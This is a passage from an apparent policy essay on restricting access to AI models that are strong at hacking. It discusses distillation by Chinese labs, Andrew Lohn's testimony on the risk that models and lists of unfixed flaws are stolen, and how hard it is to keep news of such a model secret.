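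One sign that the news had an effect is a change in what Z.ai reported. CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results on hacking tests when it released GLM-5.2 in June. Two months later, it advertised such results prominently. By then Mythos had made hacking a widely discussed skill, and Z.ai may have put more work into its models' hacking ability or just reported what it had previously ignored.

Distillation may also have contributed. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry didn't prove this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. The claim about Opus 4.8 is doubtful because that model was only about three weeks old when GLM-5.2 came out. Distillation in three weeks is possible, since DeepSeek's final training runs for R1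 took less than twelve days, but it would leave little time to collect Opus 4.8's answers first.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 is so much worse than the American models at exploiting flaws. That would support restricting access, because a company can't train on the answers of a model it can't reach. But the gap might also exist because the hardest skills take longest to develop, especially for a company short of chips.

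### Lohn's warning about theft

Withholding a model from the public can make it more attractive to thieves. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made this point on 30 April to a commission that advises Congress on China. In his written testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), he says that China used to have limited reasons to steal AI models, but that the best ones now give an advantage in hacking. Only a small group can test Mythos, so if China wants to know what the model can do, he writes, "they have to steal it".

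His argument about curiosity was already weakening on the day he testified, because AISI reported GPT-5.5's result that same day. Chinese analysts could now learn a good deal about what such models do by studying one on public sale, although OpenAI's safeguards would hide some of it.

Lohn's other reason for theft has held up better. The AI companies hold lists of thousands of unfixed security flaws. Such a list is a secret in the strict sense, because a full description of a flaw is all an attacker needs. Unlike model weights, the list takes no chips to use, so a thief can exploit the flaws immediately, until they are fixed. Each fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and many organizations install fixes late. Lohn therefore worries that America's lead in finding flaws could give its adversaries a large number of them to exploit.

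He still wants the government to encourage early access for defenders, as in Anthropic's project. To prevent theft, he proposes better security, with binding federal standards for the companies that can afford it. He also cautions against assuming that China puts having the strongest model above everything else, since he thinks Chinese companies compete mainly to get their cheaper models used everywhere. If he is right, they have less reason to steal Mythos and sell a copy, but an intelligence service would have little less reason to steal it.

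### Keeping the news itself secret

Anthropic restricted the model but announced it publicly. OpenAI did something similar in October 2026, when it published mathematics papers produced by a model it had not released. The papers are in one respect stronger evidence than Anthropic's announcement, because a mathematician can check a proof without seeing the model that wrote it, whereas outsiders had to trust AISI that Mythos Preview could finish the network attack. Readers still have to take OpenAI's word for how much help the model had.

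In the inequality used for the atomic bomb, *p* is the chance that the technology can work at all. Announcing the model raised *p* to 1, which the developer could have avoided only by saying nothing. Restricting access after that just makes a rival's project more expensive and more likely to fail, because a rival that can't query the model can't distill it or study how it behaves.

Judging by Noahpinion's account of when training ended, Anthropic seems to have kept Mythos secret from around January until the leak in late March. If Anthropic had stayed silent in April too, the public would still have learned from GPT-5.5 by the end of the month that a model could finish the network attack, so silence would have delayed that knowledge by only about three weeks. Knowing this would also have been of little use to OpenAI, which was already building such a model and must have thought success likely.

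Defensive work makes a model especially hard to keep secret, because every organization that joins could leak the news. Anthropic's partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. If each of 50 organizations had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the news in any week, it would have a 60 per cent chance of staying secret for one week and a 2 per cent chance of staying secret for eight. The 1 per cent is invented, but at any realistic rate the news would not stay secret for long among so many people.

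Reporting the flaws would also have attracted attention. Anthropic could have reported a single old flaw in OpenBSD without saying how it found it, but thousands of reports, many of them about flaws that experts had missed for years, would have made recipients ask questions. Attackers can keep this kind of capability secret more easily than defenders can, because a government or criminal group that wanted to use the flaws for attacks would not report them.

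A company that stays silent about a model also can't sell it, use it to attract staff and investors, or let an outside body like AISI publish test results. Its silence leaves other people without a warning. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used AISI's results to urge organizations to improve their defenses, which they could not have done if they had never heard of the model. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long, and on that assumption three more weeks of secrecy would have set defenders back more than competitors.
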